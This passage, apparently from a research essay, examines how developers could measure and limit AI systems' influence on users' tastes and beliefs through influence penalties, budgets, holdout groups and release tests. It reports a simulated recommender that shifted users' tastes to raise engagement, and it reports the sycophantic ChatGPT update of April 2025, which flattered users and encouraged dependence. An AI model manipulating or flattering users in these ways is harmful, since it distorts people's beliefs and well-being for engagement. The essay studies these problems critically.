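r(current tastes) + ν₁ × r(initial tastes) + ν₂ × r(natural tastes)

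The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much engagement the recommender gives up to avoid shifting tastes. The table shows average totals for simulated users, with all three terms weighted equally. The short-sighted recommender maximizes immediate engagement, and the others maximize engagement over time.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
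| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving people to tastes that were easier to satisfy. The penalized version's higher sum is expected, because it was trained to maximize that sum. Its 30 percent drop in engagement is more informative. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop as slight, but a company might not. They also designed the simulation so that shifting tastes would increase engagement, which may not be true of every real platform.

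These figures come from the simulated users' true tastes, which a real developer could not see. When the researchers used their learned user model instead, it ranked the penalized and unpenalized recommenders correctly but made the unpenalized one look safer than it was. The model estimated the unpenalized recommender's score under natural tastes at 2.05, when the true score was −1.09.

### A budget for influence

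Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a limit instead of a penalty. They compare a person's preferences θ under the policy being trained, π, with the same person's preferences under a reference policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = distance between the average θₜ under π and the average θₜ under π₀

The system may then maximize its reward only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step.

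B is the total budget for influence. Kanwal and Tran leave the reference policy open because the right choice depends on the setting. It might sometimes be minimal intervention, but for an AI tutor they suggest a human tutor. If the baseline were no tutor, a student's new interest in mathematics would count against the budget even if any good teacher would have inspired it.

They intend δ to limit how fast preferences change, but as written, it limits the size of the gap at any moment, so the whole permitted gap could open in a single step. To limit speed, they would need to cap the change in Δ from one step to the next. They report no experiments and call the formulation a starting point.

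### Release tests on average influence

A developer could use a comparison group to decide whether to release a model. It would randomly assign users to the new model, the current one or no assistant, and ask everyone the same questions before and after the trial. If the new model moved the average answer away from the no-assistant group's by more than a set limit, the developer would hold it back. The whole confidence interval for that difference should fall within the limit, since otherwise a model could pass just because the trial was too small to detect its effect.

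Google DeepMind has added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) and already uses trials with comparison groups to inform its tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, 2026). The trials compare people who have no AI with people who talk to a model under "explicit" or "non-explicit" steering. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports such experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, including effects on decisions with real stakes. Like other persuasion trials, these measure influence in arranged interactions rather than in ordinary use.

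### What OpenAI's product test missed

The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 shows how a company can run a randomized test and still miss the model's influence on users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that OpenAI tried a handful of candidate versions on some of its users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day when they used it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language.

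OpenAI released HH anyway. It says it had no specific test for sycophancy before launch and trusted the positive signals from users over the doubts of its expert testers. Randomization made the comparison between versions fair, but flattery can raise both users' preference for a version and their daily use of it. If some users had come to depend on the flattery, their extra visits would have counted in HH's favor.

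A survey of users' beliefs might not have revealed the whole problem either. The comparison group presumably had the March version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI restored after withdrawing HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was sycophantic too, so only a group without ChatGPT could have revealed the influence the two versions shared.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised better A/B tests, but did not say whether they would measure changes in users.

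Harm to a few people is particularly hard to see in an average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many would have happened without ChatGPT. In a sample of conversations after August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

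If an update moved 0.15 percent of users by 2 standard deviations (SD) and left everyone else unchanged, the average would move by 0.003 SD, and a trial would need about 3.5 million people to detect the change reliably. A trial that counted the rare outcome directly would need far fewer people, about 67,000 to detect a doubling of the share with signs of psychosis from 0.07 to 0.14 percent. But OpenAI looks for those signs in conversations, so the count could only compare versions of ChatGPT with each other. A group without ChatGPT would have no conversations to search.

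### Limiting the average shift during training

A developer could also apply Kanwal and Tran's limit while training a model. The developer would have to survey the model's users and a reference group repeatedly, on the same dates. The main practical obstacle is that training can change a model many times before a month-long influence on opinions becomes visible. Simulated users would respond faster, but the limit would then be only as reliable as the simulation.

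Survey noise would also use up the budget. Suppose the developer surveys 1,000 people in each group every week, and the standard deviation of their answers is 20 points. Chance alone would produce an average weekly gap of about 0.7 points between the groups. Since a distance can't be negative, these gaps add up instead of cancelling. Unless the developer corrected for noise, the measured total over a year would average about 37 points even for a model with no influence.

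A more basic problem is that opposite shifts cancel out. Kanwal and Tran average over the ways a person's preferences might develop. A developer sees only one of those ways for each person, so it would have to average over many users instead. Suppose an assistant agrees with everyone about housing, and support for building rises from 70 to 80 among supporters and falls from 30 to 20 among opponents. If the two groups are equally large, the average stays at 50 and the measured divergence is zero. Sycophancy could easily produce this pattern. Comparing the spread of opinions as well as the average would detect it, but training might still favor influence on subjects that the surveys didn't cover.

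### Checking user models

A developer could use holdout data to check the accuracy of a user model like the one Carroll and colleagues propose. The developer would train the model without the holdout group's answers, use it to predict how that group's opinions would change, and compare the prediction with the actual change. The developer could repeat the check with groups that had older versions of the system.

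This would test the model on people without the system, where usage records help least because they come only from people who were using one. It could also expose errors like the one in the simulation, where the user model made the unpenalized recommender look safer than it was. The developer would need outcomes it could measure in both groups, such as survey answers or choices from the same menu, since people without the system produce no clicks.

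A model that fails the check against the holdout group is a poor guide for training, but one that passes may still be wrong about a policy unlike any in its data. If a developer keeps adjusting the model until it matches the holdout group, it can no longer use the same data to test the model, so it should set some aside. Holdout data are still well suited to checking the model, because the experiment measures the same kind of group average that the model predicts.

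### Subtracting a baseline from each user's reward

The most ambitious use would be to correct the reward for each user. A developer might measure how far each user's opinion moved, subtract the average movement in the holdout group, and treat the remainder as the system's influence. This would require measuring every user's opinions repeatedly.

If the developer simply subtracted the remainder from the reward, the holdout data would make no difference. The holdout average is the same number whatever the system does, so subtracting it changes every score equally and leaves their order as it was. The system would learn to avoid moving opinions upward, whatever they would have done without it. For the holdout group to matter, the developer would have to penalize the size of the remainder, ignoring its sign:

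penalty for user i = |shift of user i − average shift in the holdout group|

In a hypothetical group of 100 users, users 1 to 10 would shift their opinion by 20 points without the system, and the rest would not move. With the system, users 11 to 20 would shift by 20 points instead.

| Users | Shift without the system | Shift with the system | True effect | Estimate after subtracting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
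| 1 to 10 | 20 | 0 | −20 | −2 |
| 11 to 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| 21 to 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

In both conditions, ten people shift by 20 points and ninety do not, so the average shift is 2 and the distributions of shifts are identical. A trial of any size would show no difference between the groups, although the system changed the outcome for twenty people. Subtracting the average of 2 from each user's shift gives the wrong answer for all 100 users. It captures little of the system's effect on users 1 to 10, who would have changed their minds without it, and it shows an influence on 80 people whom the system never affected.

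The penalties add up to 10 × 2 + 10 × 18 + 80 × 2 = 360. If the system had influenced nobody, users 1 to 10 would have shifted on their own, and the total would be 10 × 18 + 90 × 2, which is also 360. Training would therefore not favor the harmless system. It would favor a system that moved everyone by exactly 2 points, because the penalty would then be zero, even though all 100 people would end up in a different place than they would have without the system.

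The subtraction would work if the developer could identify users 1 to 10 in advance from measured traits, because it could then use a baseline of 20 for them and 0 for the others. But traits seldom predict opinion changes that well.

### How long the estimates stay valid

A developer can compare several models at once with a single no-AI group, because what people would do without an assistant does not depend on which model is being tested. If nine models share the no-AI group, it should be about three times as large as each model's group, because errors in its results affect every comparison.

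However, the no-AI group's answers go out of date as events change people's minds. Suppose the group's support for building more housing averages 52 in March and, after a summer of rising rents, 55 in September. If users of a new model average 57 in September, the model's effect is 2 points, but a developer that reused the March figure would report 5. Researchers can use the same group for each new model, but they have to keep surveying it. Interference also makes the group less of a no-AI baseline over time, because its members hear more and more from people who use AI.

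Estimates for people using a system go out of date faster, because they describe one version of it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, or about one every ten weeks. A year-long trial of ChatGPT in that period would have measured the combined effect of several versions, and would not have shown what the next one would do. A model in training changes with every training update, so a developer would always have to extrapolate from a slightly different model.

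### Who runs long holdouts

Platforms can maintain a comparison group for years. Since 2013, Facebook has randomly kept 0.5 percent of its users free of ads in their main feed. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, explain that Facebook assigns people when they join and never changes the assignment. The holdout group therefore consists of people who have never seen ads in that feed, and it keeps gaining new members.

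In 2022, the researchers asked 53,083 people in thirteen countries whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for a randomly chosen payment. People who saw no ads valued a month of Facebook at a median of $31.95, and people who saw ads valued it at $31.04. The difference was not significant, and the survey could reliably detect a gap of $3.18. People without ads were more likely to complete the survey (3.1 against 2.4 percent), so the respondents in the two groups may not be fully comparable. The study measured how much people valued Facebook, not whether years of ads had changed their beliefs or tastes, though the researchers could have used the same groups to test that.

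*Better Feeds* (2025), a set of proposals from the Knight-Georgetown Institute's expert group on recommender systems, reports that many platforms keep holdout groups. Product teams run thousands of experiments a year, but they judge them by measures the company selects. The institute wants platforms to continuously run holdouts that each last at least 12 months, publish the combined results and submit them to independent audits. It suggests these holdouts could help platforms meet their duty to assess risks under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

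This would make existing data far more useful, but how useful would depend on what the platforms measured. The Knight-Georgetown Institute emphasizes retention, satisfaction and long-term value to users, and measuring these would not show whether beliefs or tastes had changed. People in the proposed groups would also keep an older design of the feed rather than have no feed.

No AI developer appears to have published a holdout on users' beliefs or well-being that lasted more than a few weeks. The closest is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), by OpenAI and MIT, which combines a 28-day trial with an automated analysis of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, and the conversation and survey data had no randomized comparison group. Developers may run longer experiments privately.

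### Cost and consent

Paying people to give up assistants for a year would be expensive but possible. The ChatGPT deactivation experiment paid $40 a week, or $2,080 a year per person. Detecting an effect of 0.034 SD with a single survey takes about 27,000 people. Half of them would give up AI, so the payments would total about $28 million. If participants also answered a survey beforehand, and those answers predicted the later ones very well, 5,000 people would be enough and the payments would total about $5 million. The real cost would be higher, because many people who would accept this rate for two weeks would want a higher one for a year.

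Holding back a new feature costs much less than a deactivation experiment, because people don't need payment to go without something they have never had. But a company can run a holdout without its users knowing. Facebook assigns people to its ad holdout automatically, and no ethics board reviewed the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Few people would complain about seeing fewer ads, but losing an AI assistant for a year could matter a great deal to a student or someone who relies on one to cope with a disability.

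Medical researchers usually justify withholding a treatment by pointing to uncertainty about whether it does more good than harm. That argument is reasonable for features such as memory or a more affectionate personality, whose long-term effects nobody knows. It is much weaker for an assistant's help with homework or paperwork, where the benefit is clear. A developer could therefore withhold only features whose effects are uncertain. It could also introduce a feature to groups of users in random order over several months, so that everyone eventually gets it, although the comparison would end when the last group received it.

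The people who get the system need protection too. If early results suggest that a version encourages delusions, the developer can't keep users on it for another ten months to get a more precise estimate. Medical trials set rules in advance for stopping early, and a long holdout would need similar rules for both groups.

The surveys carry a risk, because they would ask many people about their politics, relationships and state of mind, and link the answers to their conversations. A developer could use those records to increase a model's influence as well as to limit it. Hackenburg and colleagues made models more persuasive by training them on the same kind of data, records of how conversations had changed people's opinions. An outside body could hold the individual answers and give the developer only group averages. The averages would be enough for a release test or a check on a user model,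 but not for adjusting each user's reward.
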